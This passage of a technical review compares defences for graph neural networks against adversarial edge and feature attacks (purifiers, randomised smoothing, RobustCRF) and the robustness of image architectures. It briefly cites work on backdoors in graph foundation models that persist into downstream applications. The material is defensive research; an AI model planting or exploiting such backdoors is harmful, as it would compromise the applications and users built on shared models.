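| arXiv | 50% | 33.1% | 35.0% | Out of memory | Out of memory | 42.3% |

On the two smaller graphs, GPR-GAE keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy and most of it under attack. On arXiv, it lowers clean accuracy from 70.8% to 69.1% and raises accuracy under attack by only 6 points at the smaller attack budget and 9 at the larger. The arXiv graph may be harder to clean because it has 40 subjects and only 65% of its citations join papers on the same subject, compared with 80% on Pubmed. The 42.3% accuracy left under attack is probably too high, because it comes from a transfer attack.

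Purification also takes much more computation than the GCN. GPR-GAE scores an edge by multiplying a vector of 2,048 numbers by a matrix with 512 columns, once for each direction. By a rough count, five rounds on the arXiv graph take about 12 trillion multiplications, several hundred times as many as the three-layer GCN. A modern GPU can still do this in seconds.

### Has purification decoupled accuracy from robustness?

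Lee and Park write that their method separates accuracy and robustness into two modules, a classifier trained only for accuracy and a purifier trained only to repair graphs. They contrast this with adversarial training, whose loss they split into two parts:

loss = λ · (average loss on nodes the attack doesn't reach) + (1 − λ) · (average loss on nodes it reaches)

In a two-layer GCN, an attack reaches every node within two steps of a changed edge. A larger training budget lowers λ, so the network learns more from damaged neighbourhoods. Some researchers argue that severely damaged neighbourhoods carry little information about the correct class, so learning from them reduces accuracy on clean graphs.

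Any average over nodes can be split into two groups, and a network that handled both groups well would make both parts small, so this formula alone doesn't prove a conflict. The case for decoupling therefore depends on the experiments.

The purifier can damage clean graphs, which lowered accuracy by 0 to 0.3 points for an ordinary GCN on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, 0.9 points for a self-trained GCN on Cora, and 1.7 points on arXiv. Lee and Park also tested a version on Citeseer that cleans the graph in a single step and deletes low-scoring edges. It had higher clean accuracy than the full method but lost much more accuracy under attack. So the purifier can trade clean accuracy for robustness, although the loss is small on the small graphs.

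The attack on GPR-GAE was better than those in most first tests of a new defence. The purifier's scores are differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through all five rounds. Lee and Park tried eight attack objectives and three sizes for the random block of candidate edges that PR-BCD examines, and used the objective that worked best against their own method. As expected, accuracy falls as the budget grows, and LR-BCD, which limits the flips at each node, does less damage than PR-BCD.

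But the designers ran these tests themselves, and there still seems to be no independent re-evaluation. Both attacks also rely on gradients, so a natural next test would be EvA, the gradient-free search by Akhondzadeh and colleagues.

EvA might also be useful on large graphs. Lee and Park attacked the arXiv system only by transfer, because an adaptive gradient attack has to keep data for every edge in memory. They remark that this memory requirement could be seen as an advantage of their method, but it limits their evaluation more than it protects users, since an attacker doesn't have to use gradients.

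### Cleaning with diffusion models

Two newer purifiers adapt the idea behind DiffPure to graphs. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) present one of them, DiffSP, in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*. DiffSP randomly changes edges to drown out the attack, and a network trained on clean graphs then reverses the changes step by step. They train the classifier first and the diffusion model separately, so the classifier can stay frozen.

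Uniform noise would destroy genuine edges along with fake ones. DiffSP therefore gives more noise to edges whose nodes look suspicious, using a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality. For a node with k nearest neighbours in the classifier's last hidden layer, at distances r₁ to rₖ, it is

−1 / (average of log(rⱼ / rₖ) over the k neighbours)

The value is about 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 19 for three at distances 3.6, 3.8 and 4. A high value means that the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that an attack has pushed the node away from its usual surroundings. A second mechanism steers the reconstruction towards the input graph, because an attack changes only a few edges. If the steering is too strong, the fake edges come back.

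Under three attacks that Luo and colleagues class as targeted, average accuracy on Cora was 57.1% for a plain GCN and 76.6% for DiffSP. Under three non-targeted attacks, the figures were 66.6% and 76.2%. Other defences came close under the non-targeted attacks, where DiffSP's average lead over the best of them ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points across four graphs. On Cora, the runner-up was a robust median, with 75.1%. On a graph of Amazon photo products, DiffSP was about a point less accurate than the undefended GCN when the attack added random edges. Luo and colleagues explain that many such edges look plausible, so they mislead the purifier.

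The DiffSP paper's main results don't include accuracy on clean graphs, so they don't show how DiffSP affects accuracy when there is no attack. The paper also defines the attacker's goal in terms of the classifier alone. If the attacks ignored the purifier, the results are accuracies under transfer attacks and can't be compared with GPR-GAE's results on Cora.

*Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests its purifier, GDDM, against poisoning in the transductive setting, so the results don't show how well GDDM protects a frozen model.

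GDDM rebuilds the graph starting with no edges. It adds edges step by step and keeps only those that also exist in the attacked graph. It then deletes some edges between dissimilar nodes if at least one of the two has few neighbours. Without the check against the attacked graph, accuracy on Cora was about 32% under a non-targeted attack, however many edges the attacker had changed.

In the main test, an attack called Nettack changes up to five edges at each of a set of target nodes. With five changes on Cora, a plain GCN had 57.6% accuracy, the Jaccard filter 63.2%, DiffSP 74.5% and GDDM 78.7%. But GDDM starts by removing every edge at the target nodes, so the defender has to know which nodes the attacker chose. He and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't need this information, and its accuracy was 62.1%, 4.5 points above the plain GCN.

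GDDM also trains on a clean graph. A defender who has the clean version of the attacked graph could restore it, which would be simpler and more accurate than rebuilding it. The Pubmed results avoid this objection because He and colleagues used a model trained on Cora. GDDM uses only the number of edges each node has, so it can transfer between similar graphs. The Cora model raised accuracy on Pubmed under five changes from 65.8% to 86.9%, while a model trained on molecules reached only 69.7%. The 86.9% result assumes that the defender knows the targets, and without that knowledge accuracy was 77.4%.

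### GTrans: editing the graph through the frozen model

Jin and colleagues' method, GTrans, optimises the test graph directly, without a separate purifier, and leaves the GNN's weights fixed. In each step, it computes how a loss changes with every node feature and every existing edge, then adjusts the features or the edges to lower the loss.

The test labels are unknown, so GTrans uses a substitute for the classification loss. It drops half of the edges at random and compares each node's representation before and after. The substitute loss is lower when the two are similar and both differ from the representation the GNN computes after the features are shuffled among the nodes. Jin and colleagues proved that a small enough step on the substitute loss also lowers the true loss if the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction.

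They also argue for editing the data instead of the weights. Suppose a GNN averages the features around each node, and two nodes from different classes have averages of 0.45 and 0.53. An attacker adds one edge that changes the second average to 0.45. Because the averages are now equal, no choice of weights in the later layers can separate the two nodes, but deleting the fake edge restores the difference. This applies to networks whose averaging step is fixed. Retraining could still help if the network can learn to give more weight to a node's own features.

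The evasion test used PR-BCD on the arXiv graph. When the attacker changed 5% of the edges, accuracy was 57.5% for the plain GCN, 65.0% with a Jaccard filter and 66.3% with GTrans. At 25%, it was 19.6%, 59.2% and 63.0%. The Jaccard filter did far better here than in Lee and Park's test on the same graph. This may be because Jin and colleagues tuned its threshold after the attack, using the labels of training and validation nodes, though the two tests also differ in their budgets and settings.

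GTrans also used labels, since its loss in this test included the classification loss on the training nodes. That part alone gave 61.6% accuracy at the largest budget, compared with 52.6% for the substitute loss alone. The training and test graphs were also identical before the attack, so the owner could have replaced the attacked graph with a stored copy. Jin and colleagues don't report an attack designed against GTrans itself.

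GTrans and the Jaccard filter both remove many genuine edges along with the fake ones. After an attack with a 20% budget, GTrans removed 77% of the fake edges and 21% of the genuine ones, while the Jaccard filter removed about 75% of the fake edges and 29% of the genuine ones. Genuine edges are so much more common that both methods deleted more of them than fake ones. Accuracy still rose, because a GCN can lose many ordinary citations without changing its predictions.

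### What each method needs

| Method | What the defender must have | What it takes from the GNN | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard filter | Node features and a threshold | Nothing | Useless without informative features |
| Low-rank approximation | The number of patterns to keep | Nothing | Memory grows with the square of the number of nodes |
| GOOD-AT | A clean training graph | Gradients to train the detectors, then output scores | Out of memory on arXiv |
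| GPR-GAE | A clean training graph, without labels | Nothing | Many times the GNN's own computation |
| DiffSP | Clean training graphs | Hidden features | Out of memory on Pubmed |
| GDDM | A clean graph with similar numbers of edges per node | Nothing | Works best if the defender knows the targets |
| GTrans | Training labels, in the attack test | Hidden features and gradients | Fresh optimisation for every new graph |

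GPR-GAE can clean a large graph in batches, and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough for arXiv. In an experiment without an attacker, GTrans needed 3.9 gigabytes and 2.6 extra seconds on the largest arXiv test graph. That experiment used at most 10 optimisation steps and the attack test used 50, so cleaning an attacked graph probably takes at least five times as long.

GTrans may work without access to the deployed model's gradients. In a test with corrupted node features on Cora, Jin and colleagues used one GNN to clean the graph and passed the cleaned graph to another, which raised the second network's accuracy from 48.3% to 70.7%. Someone who can only query a hosted GNN could therefore try cleaning graphs with a model of their own.

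### Graphs whose neighbours normally differ

Filters based on similarity assume that genuine neighbours resemble each other. On Cora, 80% of the edges join papers on the same subject, so a filter that deleted every edge between subjects would keep most of the graph. On Chameleon, a graph of linked Wikipedia pages, only 23% of the edges join pages of the same class. The same filter would delete the other 77%, including edges that a GNN may need to classify the pages. Fraud detection could have a similar problem, because fraudsters often connect to ordinary customers and those links are part of the evidence.

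Purifiers that optimise through the model can have the same bias. In the arXiv test, 65% of the clean graph's edges joined papers on the same subject, and the attack lowered this to 55%. GTrans then raised it to 69%, higher than before the attack.

Similarity filters also fail when nodes have no useful features. PolBlogs is a graph of links between political blogs, with no text. In Luo and colleagues' non-targeted attacks, a plain GCN averaged 82.2% accuracy on it, while the Jaccard filter averaged 50.8%, which is about chance for two classes. If a blog's only feature is its own identity, no two blogs have a feature in common, so the filter probably deleted every edge.

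A learned purifier can infer from the clean graph which kinds of nodes are normally linked, so it doesn't have to assume that linked nodes are similar. Lee and Park report that the purifier GPR-GAE protected better than either ordinary or adversarial training on Chameleon under adaptive attacks. Chameleon has only 890 nodes, though, and they compare GPR-GAE with the simpler filters only on citation graphs.

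## How can a frozen GNN's predictions be corrected, and is it worth doing?

A defender can leave a manipulated graph as it is and correct the GNN's predictions instead, usually by running the frozen GNN on many randomly altered copies of the graph and combining the results. Randomised smoothing takes a vote among them and can guarantee that a small enough attack wouldn't change the outcome. RobustCRF mixes them with the GNN's original output and offers no such guarantee. For the small GNNs in most experiments, correction is hardly worth doing, because the gains are tiny and retraining takes little computation. Correction makes more sense for large graph models that many people share and can't retrain, but the evidence that it protects those models is weak.

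### Voting over random graphs

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, were the first to apply randomised smoothing to GNNs. Noise can shift every colour value in an image slightly, but an edge either exists or doesn't, so noise for a graph adds or removes edges at random. As with images, the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent prediction, here for each node.

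Real graphs have so few edges that flipping every pair of nodes with the same probability would add too many random links. The version of Cora ML in this study has 2,810 papers with about six links each, and a flip probability of 1% would add about 28 random links per paper. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete each existing edge with probability p₋ and add each missing edge with a much smaller probability, p₊. In one experiment, with p₋ at 0.4 and p₊ at 0.00002, the noise removed 40% of the links and added only about 160 across the whole graph. The method can flip node features in the same way, such as the entries that record which words a paper uses.

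The proof is easiest to follow when the noise only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge with probability 0.8, and the GNN labels a paper "biology" in 90% of the random versions of the clean graph. An attacker adds two fake citations. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the noise deletes both of them, and the result has the same distribution as a noisy version of the clean graph. Biology therefore keeps at least 0.64 × 90% = 57.6% of the votes and still wins. With three fake citations, the guaranteed share falls to 46%, which is no longer a majority, so the proof fails.

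An operator usually sees the graph only after the attack, and wants to know whether the prediction would have been the same without the fake edges. Suppose biology gets 90% of the votes on the observed graph, which contains two fake edges. At least one fake edge survives in 36% of the random versions, and in the worst case all of these vote for biology. The other 64% must supply the remaining 54 percentage points, so biology would win at least 54/64, or 84%, of the votes on the clean graph. By the same calculation, the guarantee holds for up to seven fake edges. Attackers mostly add edges, so Bojchevski and colleagues regard this as the more useful certificate.

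The general proof also covers noise that adds edges. It groups all possible noisy graphs by how much more likely each graph is to come from the clean graph than from the attacked one. An attack that adds a edges and deletes d edges gives only a + d + 1 groups, whatever the size of the graph, while an earlier method could need up to n⁴ groups for n nodes. The worst possible classifier would place its votes for the correct class in the groups that the attack makes rarest. If the correct class still has more than half of the votes with this classifier, no attack of that size can change the answer, whatever the GNN.

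A certificate requires predictions on many random graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues used 1,000 to pick the winning class and a million to estimate its share of the votes with 99% confidence. On Cora ML with a small GCN, this took less than 25 minutes for all test nodes, or about half a second per node. Each random graph gives a prediction for every node at once, so certifying a single new node takes almost as long as certifying all of them. A vote over 10,000 graphs without a certificate should take about 15 seconds.

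The certified changes are small. For changes to the words in a paper, with p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, the average certificate for a GCN covered ten deleted words or three added ones. With a single flip probability of 10%, it covered two deleted or two added words. Added edges were the hardest to certify, because most papers have few links and a handful of fake ones can outweigh them. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust to changes in the graph's edges. They also acknowledge that the proof uses only the GNN's predictions, so it must allow for harm from an edge on the far side of the graph, even if the GNN only uses information from nodes up to two steps away.

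### What the vote does to clean accuracy

Smoothing works only if the GNN can classify noisy graphs, so Bojchevski and colleagues trained their networks on noisy graphs. Feature noise then changed clean accuracy by at most 2 points, and some of it improved accuracy, which they compare to the effect of dropout. Edge noise lowered clean accuracy more as the flip probabilities rose. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which more noise gives larger certificates but a less accurate classifier. The tradeoff also applies to a variant that splits the graph into fixed parts and combines their predictions by vote, because each part contains too little information about a node.

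A frozen GNN wasn't trained on noisy graphs. *CiDer* (Liang, Du and colleagues) measured how much this matters. Its noise deletes 66% of the edges and adds none. On the three smaller graphs, it also deletes 65% of the words in each paper and adds 1% of the words that the paper doesn't use. In Cora ML, an average paper uses about 51 words from the dictionary. The noise leaves about 18 of them and adds about 28 random ones.

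The table shows the accuracy of smoothed two-layer GCNs when nobody attacks them.

| Graph | Ordinary training | Training on noisy graphs | Ordinary training, with CiDer's denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18% | 76% | 79% |
| Cora ML | 27% | 81% | 82% |
| Citeseer | 19% | 68% | 71% |
| Pubmed | 45% | 72% | 78% |

Without a denoiser, smoothing makes an ordinary GCN almost useless. CiDer solves this by putting a diffusion model in front of the frozen classifier, as denoised smoothing does for images. The denoiser first restores each node's features, then uses them to predict which edges are genuine. It does this in a single step on a small neighbourhood cut out around the node being classified, so it never processes the whole graph. The same denoiser can be used with any GNN that takes the same kind of graph as input.

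The accuracies in the last column may be too high. Liang and colleagues set aside 20% of each graph for testing and trained the denoiser on most of the rest, but they describe the GCN's test set as every node outside its small training and validation sets. If the accuracies refer to that larger set, the denoiser was trained on the clean neighbourhoods of most test papers and could partly restore them through memorisation. The same problem distorted early results on adversarial training for graphs.

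Noise that adds edges can be even more harmful to an ordinary GNN. Gosch and colleagues added about 1% of all possible edges in their smoothing test, a level that Bojchevski and colleagues consider destructive. This probably explains much of the ordinary GCN's large loss of clean accuracy in that test. A frozen GNN with a good denoiser can do much better when the noise only deletes edges, but the defender needs a clean graph to train the denoiser.

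### RobustCRF: correcting an output with its neighbours

RobustCRF, from *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields*, tries to limit the loss of clean accuracy by keeping some weight on the GNN's original answer. A conditional random field is a probability distribution over many quantities, in which linked quantities tend to have similar values. In RobustCRF, each element of the field is a whole graph with all its node features, rather than a single node. A link joins two of these graphs if they differ by no more than a radius r, for example 100 edge flips.

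Let Y(a) be the GNN's output for input a, and Ỹ(a) the corrected output. The field gives every set of corrected outputs an energy:

E = σ · Σ ‖Ỹ(a) − Y(a)‖² + (1 − σ) · Σ g(a,b) · ‖Ỹ(a) − Ỹ(b)‖²

The first sum runs over all inputs and grows as the corrected outputs move away from the GNN's predictions. The second runs over all linked pairs and grows when similar inputs get different outputs. The factor g(a,b) measures how similar two inputs are, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums. The probability of a set of outputs is proportional to exp(−E), so the most likely set has the lowest energy E.

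Nobody can compute this minimum over all possible graphs. With only two edge flips, Cora already has almost seven trillion neighbours. RobustCRF therefore corrects one output at a time and holds the others fixed. The energy is then a sum of squared distances, and setting its derivative to zero gives a weighted mean:

new Ỹ(a) = ( σ · Y(a) + (1 − σ) · Σ g(a,b) · Ỹ(b) ) / ( σ + (1 − σ) · Σ g(a,b) )

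A misprint in the paper's derivation drops the minus sign from the exponent of the distribution for a single output, which would make the weighted mean the least likely output instead of the most likely. The formula for the mean is correct.

Suppose a node belongs to one of two classes, and after an attack the GNN gives the true class a score of 0.45, so its answer is wrong. RobustCRF samples five similar inputs, for which the true class scores 0.60, 0.55, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.58, and all similarities are 1. The five scores add up to 2.78. With σ = 0.5, the corrected score is

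(0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 2.78) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.538

which is above 0.5, so the answer is now right. With σ = 0.9, it is

(0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 2.78) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 5) = 0.488

and the answer stays wrong. The correction works here for any σ below about 0.85. A high σ protects clean accuracy because it changes few answers, but for the same reason it repairs few wrong ones.

The correction can run more than once, so that each neighbour's output is corrected before it is used to correct the original graph's. The designers used five samples and two rounds, which takes 31 runs of the GNN, with one for the original graph, five for its neighbours and 25 for their neighbours.

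With σ set to 0, every similarity set to 1 and only one round, RobustCRF ignores the original output and returns a plain average of the neighbours, 0.556 in the example. The RobustCRF paper therefore describes randomised smoothing as a special case of its method. This is right if the GNN returns only labels, but averaging scores differs slightly from taking a vote. RobustCRF also lacks the main benefit of smoothing, which is certification. Even if five random copies all get the same label, a defender can be 99% confident only that this label would win at least 40% of the votes, which is too low to certify anything.

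### What the correction achieves

The table compares a GCN with a GCN corrected by RobustCRF. The feature attacks use PGD to change the node features. The edge attack, Dice, changes 10% of the edges by deleting edges within classes and adding edges between them.

| Graph | Attack | Clean accuracy, GCN alone and corrected | Accuracy under attack, GCN alone and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Features | 80.66% → 80.63% | 76.38% → 76.41% |
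| Citeseer | Features | 70.37% → 70.30% | 67.57% → 67.90% |
| Pubmed | Features | 78.16% → 78.20% | 74.86% → 75.17% |
| CS (co-authors) | Features | 89.15% → 88.16% | 86.90% → 85.60% |
| arXiv citations | Features | 60.41% → 60.28% | 50.24% → 50.10% |
| Cora | Edges | 83.42% → 83.52% | 81.87% → 82.44% |
| Cora ML | Edges | 85.60% → 85.69% | 83.34% → 84.71% |
| Citeseer | Edges | 70.66% → 72.16% | 71.76% → 71.48% |
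| PolBlogs | Edges | 95.16% → 95.40% | 87.14% → 90.46% |

RobustCRF mostly preserves clean accuracy, as intended, but adds almost no robustness against PGD. The gain on Cora is 0.03 points, less than one test paper per run, while accuracy varied by about 0.7 points between runs. On CS and the arXiv graph, the corrected network did slightly worse than the GCN, with or without an attack. The paper lists 31,971 nodes for the arXiv graph, which has 169,343 in full, so its arXiv results aren't comparable with those from other studies.

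The gains against random noise in the features were somewhat larger, at 0.4 points on Cora, 0.8 on Pubmed and 1.6 on Citeseer. This fits the design, which the paper links to average robustness around an input rather than worst-case robustness.

The largest gain under PGD was on Texas, a graph with only 183 nodes, where accuracy rose from 52.97% to 62.16%. Clean accuracy rose slightly more, from 51.35% to 61.08%, and the attack hadn't reduced the plain GCN's accuracy. The plain GCN's accuracy on Texas also varied by about 19 points between runs, so the gain is weak evidence of better robustness.

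The 3.3-point gain on PolBlogs is the best result, and it is larger than the variation between runs. GOOD-AT, the filter that trains 20 detectors of fake edges, did slightly better in the same test, with 90.93%. The attack was also weak. It lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 1.6 points on Cora, and on Citeseer the GCN was more accurate after the attack than before.

The correction also seems unlikely to repair much damage from fake edges. On Cora, the radius for edge attacks is 2% of the number of edges, or 104 flips, and the sampling formula gives 52 flips on average. RobustCRF picks the pairs to flip at random, and more than 99.8% of pairs have no edge between them, so nearly every flip adds one. Each sampled graph therefore keeps the attacker's fake edges and adds about 52 random ones. Any given paper in Cora gains an edge in only about one sample in 26, so for most attacked papers the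 GNN gets almost the same neighbourhood in every sample and should make the same mistake. The settings for PolBlogs are similar, and the RobustCRF paper doesn't explain why the gain there is so much larger. Smoothing with a high deletion probability is more likely to remove the fake edges, but it lowers clean accuracy.

The paper gives a separate best σ and radius for each graph. σ ranges from 0.5 on CS to 0.9 on Cora and Pubmed for feature attacks, and from 0.05 to 0.2 for edge attacks. The paper doesn't report how these values were chosen. If they were chosen by accuracy under the same attacks, some of the gain comes from tuning that a real defender couldn't do without knowing the attack in advance.

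The RobustCRF paper reports no attack aimed at the method. An attack on the features would be easy to build, because the weighted mean it computes has simple gradients. The attacker could run PGD on the average output for several sampled inputs instead of the output for a single input. In the worked example, this would push the neighbours' scores below 0.5 along with the original's. The small gains against PGD could therefore disappear, as most gains from wrappers around image classifiers did.

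Applying RobustCRF to three GNNs that already had a training-time defence changed their accuracy under PGD by between −0.04 and +0.35 points on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, so it adds little to robust training either.

### How the price compares with retraining

On the designers' hardware, a prediction took 0.26 seconds without the correction, 16.40 seconds with five samples and two rounds, and almost four minutes with twenty samples. These times are meaningful only when compared with the time needed to train a new network.

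All the GNNs in this study have two layers and a width of 16. On Cora, such a GCN has about 23,000 weights, and the designers trained it for 300 passes through the graph. If a forward-backward pass counts as three forward passes, training took about 900 forward passes. RobustCRF adds 30 forward passes to every prediction run, so after 30 runs, or a month of daily updates, it has used as much computation as training the network. Adversarial training with a 20-step attack would need about 18,900 forward passes, which RobustCRF would match after about 630 runs. The actual computation for adversarial training would be somewhat higher, because an attack on edges also has to examine pairs of nodes that aren't linked.

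Both approaches take little computation for a GNN of this size, so the decision depends on robustness and on what data the operator has. If the training graph and its labels are available, adversarial training offers much larger robustness gains, as Gosch and colleagues found on unseen nodes, usually for a small loss of clean accuracy. An operator without labels could train a graph purifier such as GPR-GAE, which needs only a clean graph, or restore a stored copy of the graph if its old edges never change.

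### Corrections that use the graph's own labels

Some methods correct a node's prediction using the predictions for its neighbours in the graph. *Robust Node Classification on Graphs* (Zhuang and Al Hasan, 2022) introduced one called LInDT. It estimates a table of probabilities that a node with one predicted label really belongs to another class, and uses the table to draw new labels over several rounds. If a node's new label differs from its label in the previous round or from the GNN's original prediction, LInDT treats the node as uncertain and replaces its label with one from its neighbours. For example, under the majority rule, a node with three red neighbours, two yellow and one blue becomes red.

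Zhuang and Al Hasan report better results than eight other defences on five graphs. But LInDT isn't purely post-hoc, because they train the GNN with random labels on 10% of the training nodes to make it less sensitive to errors. The method also assumes that linked nodes usually share a class and that the attacker has corrupted only a few predictions. An attacker who targets one node can work around it by linking that node to several papers on another subject, whose labels then count in the vote. In the example of papers A, B and C, A has one genuine neighbour in biology and one fake neighbour in physics, so a majority vote is tied.

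*Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (2026) corrects predictions one step earlier, inside the network. Its method, TTReFT, keeps the GNN's weights frozen and learns small changes to the internal representations of a few nodes, using signals from the test graph instead of labels. It is meant to fix errors on test data in general rather than those caused by attacks, so its results don't show whether it would work against an adversary.

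### Large graph models that users can't retrain

The RobustCRF paper justifies the method by the growing use of pre-trained models, and the thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* still presents it as a way to strengthen any pre-trained GNN. A GCN trained on Cora for a few hundred passes is a poor example of such a model. Graph foundation models, which have appeared since, are better examples. They learn from some graphs and then work on others.

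*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that classify nodes in a new graph without labels from that graph or further training. For example, a model trained on the arXiv citation graph sorts the papers in Cora into subjects that weren't classes in its training graph. All 13 use the text attached to each node. Four compare a GNN's representation of a node with a description of each class, four are large language models that receive the node's text and links written out in words, and five give a language model special tokens that represent the graph. A user of such a model has no labels to retrain it with, so it stays frozen.

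The table shows the average loss of accuracy as a percentage of clean accuracy, so a loss of 18% would take a model from 60% to about 49%.

| Kind of model | Attack on edges | Attack on texts |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 18.37% | 8.28% |
| Language model that reads the graph as text | 3.10% | 21.19% |
| Language model that reads graph tokens | 2.45% | 20.27% |

These results are for transfer attacks, because the researchers computed the manipulated graphs on a separate GCN. An attacker with access to the model would probably do more damage.

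The GNN-based models could benefit most from a correction for changed edges, and running them 31 times per prediction is practical. The language models lose little accuracy when edges are changed, and several of them have seven or eight billion weights, so the same correction would take far more computation for a smaller benefit. The existing graph defences that Zhang and colleagues tested in this setting didn't consistently make the models more robust, and some lowered clean accuracy.

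Some users may not need a shared model. The most accurate of the 13 shared models classified 68.45% of the Cora test papers correctly, and the best GNN-based one 63.10%. A small GCN trained on 140 labelled papers reaches about 80%, although the test sets differ. Someone who can label 20 nodes per class may do better with their own small GNN, which they can also train for robustness. Shared models make more sense when new graphs keep arriving and nobody has time to label them.

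A shared model also gives an attacker a single target. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, studied six public models that convert every input into one common representation before making a prediction. For three of the six, changes to the input cut accuracy by at least half on one or more datasets. GraphAny was the most vulnerable, and changing about four feature values per node halved its accuracy. For the other two, OFA and ZeroG, the attack rewrote the class descriptions, so one edit affected every node in a class. Operators often write these descriptions themselves, which would rule out this attack.

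Kumar and Mishra also tried defences at the level of the common representation, including one adapted from randomised smoothing. On models with a continuous representation, smoothing weakened the ordinary attack, but attempts to make the representation more robust failed against an adaptive attacker. On GFT, which assigns each node one of a fixed set of tokens, strong smoothing noise raised the attack's success rate to 82% because the noise itself changed the tokens. A correction that works on a small GCN may harm a shared model built differently.

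This kind of correction cannot fix every fault in a shared model. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a compromised model can carry a backdoor into the applications that people build on it. RobustCRF would probably not help, because the graphs it samples differ from the input by a few random edges and would usually still contain the trigger. The survey *Graph Foundation Models* (2025) calls theoretical guarantees of robustness crucial before such models are used in healthcare, finance or cybersecurity.

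Detecting an attack may be more practical than correcting its effects. Kumar and Mishra flagged inputs whose representations would be unlikely for clean data. For models whose representation is a short list of continuous numbers, this separated attacked inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, and it kept working against an adaptive attacker. The threshold also wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, which an operator would have to check by hand or leave unanswered.

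## How much does the answer depend on the architecture?

There is good evidence that some architectures gain more from robust training than others, and that some defences fit only one family of networks. Post-hoc defences can be wrapped around any network, but the same wrapper can work well on one network and badly on another.

### Image networks with the same robust training

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, or vision transformers (ViTs), which cut it into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Two earlier comparisons summarised in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that transformers have no inherent advantage in robustness.

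Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared a ViT, ConvNeXt and Isotropic ConvNeXt, all with 22 to 29 million weights. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network that shrinks the picture in stages. Isotropic ConvNeXt falls between the other two, keeping the ViT's layout but using convolutions instead of attention. They also varied the stem (the first layers, which turn pixels into vectors). A patch stem cuts the picture into separate squares, while a convolutional stem passes several small, overlapping filters over it.

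All six networks below had 300 passes of adversarial training with a budget of 4/255. The last column shows accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of length 2, a kind of attack not used in their training.

| Network | Stem | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Patches | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| ViT | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt | Patches | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
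| Isotropic ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Patches | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% |

With patch stems, the ViT and Isotropic ConvNeXt perform almost equally well, so ConvNeXt's lead over the ViT probably comes from its layout rather than its use of convolutions. Giving the ViT a convolutional stem removes most of that lead. The change adds 8% to the ViT's computation and raises both clean and robust accuracy by more than 3 points.

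The training recipe matters more than the choice between the ViT and ConvNeXt. Singh and colleagues first trained both from random weights for 50 epochs with little data augmentation, which gave 31.8% robust accuracy for the ViT and 37.1% for ConvNeXt. Starting from an ordinarily trained network, augmenting the images heavily and training for longer added about 12 points to each. Other groups had reported between 36.6% and 39.2% for the same ViT. A comparison that takes its two architectures from different papers may therefore mostly reflect differences in the recipes.

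Larger networks showed a similar pattern. With convolutional stems and close to 90 million weights, ConvNeXt had 56.1% robust accuracy and the ViT 54.7%, but the ViT was 7 points more accurate against the ℓ2 attack. Singh and colleagues concluded that neither family is clearly better.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in every family. The three small networks with convolutional stems started between 79.2% and 80.9%, and each lost roughly 7 to 11 points. InternImage, a more recent convolutional network, fell from 83.5% to 72.9%. These losses are close to the average of 8.5 points that Bunzel found for ImageNet.

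### Width, depth and pre-training

Adding weights usually helps robust training, but their distribution across the network also matters. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that larger networks are more robust and that deeper networks can be more robust than shallower ones with the same number of weights. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested hundreds of depth and width settings on CIFAR-10 and found no substantial correlation between robustness and either depth or width alone. Robustness varied widely among networks with the same amount of computation, depending on the division of layers and channels between stages.

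Part of the disagreement may come from the training objective. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that widening a network while keeping the same weight on stability (β in TRADES) makes it more accurate on clean images but less stable under perturbation, and can make it less robust overall. Researchers who tune this weight on a small network and reuse it on a wide one will therefore underestimate how robust the wide one can be.

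Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for rules that hold on both small and large images. One concerns the ratio of width to depth, which they average over all stages except the last. The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks, so its ratio is

(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32

The most robust networks in the random sample had width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, so they were deeper and narrower than ResNet-50. Small changes helped too. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function with SiLU, a smooth one, raised its clean accuracy on ImageNet from 56.1% to 58.2% and its accuracy against ten-step PGD from 30.6% to 34.1%.

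Together, their rules raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-101 on ImageNet from 39.8% to 46.3%, but that of a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 only from 65.0% to 66.3%. Activation functions with learned parameters had seemed better than fixed ones in earlier work on CIFAR, but they did worse on ImageNet.

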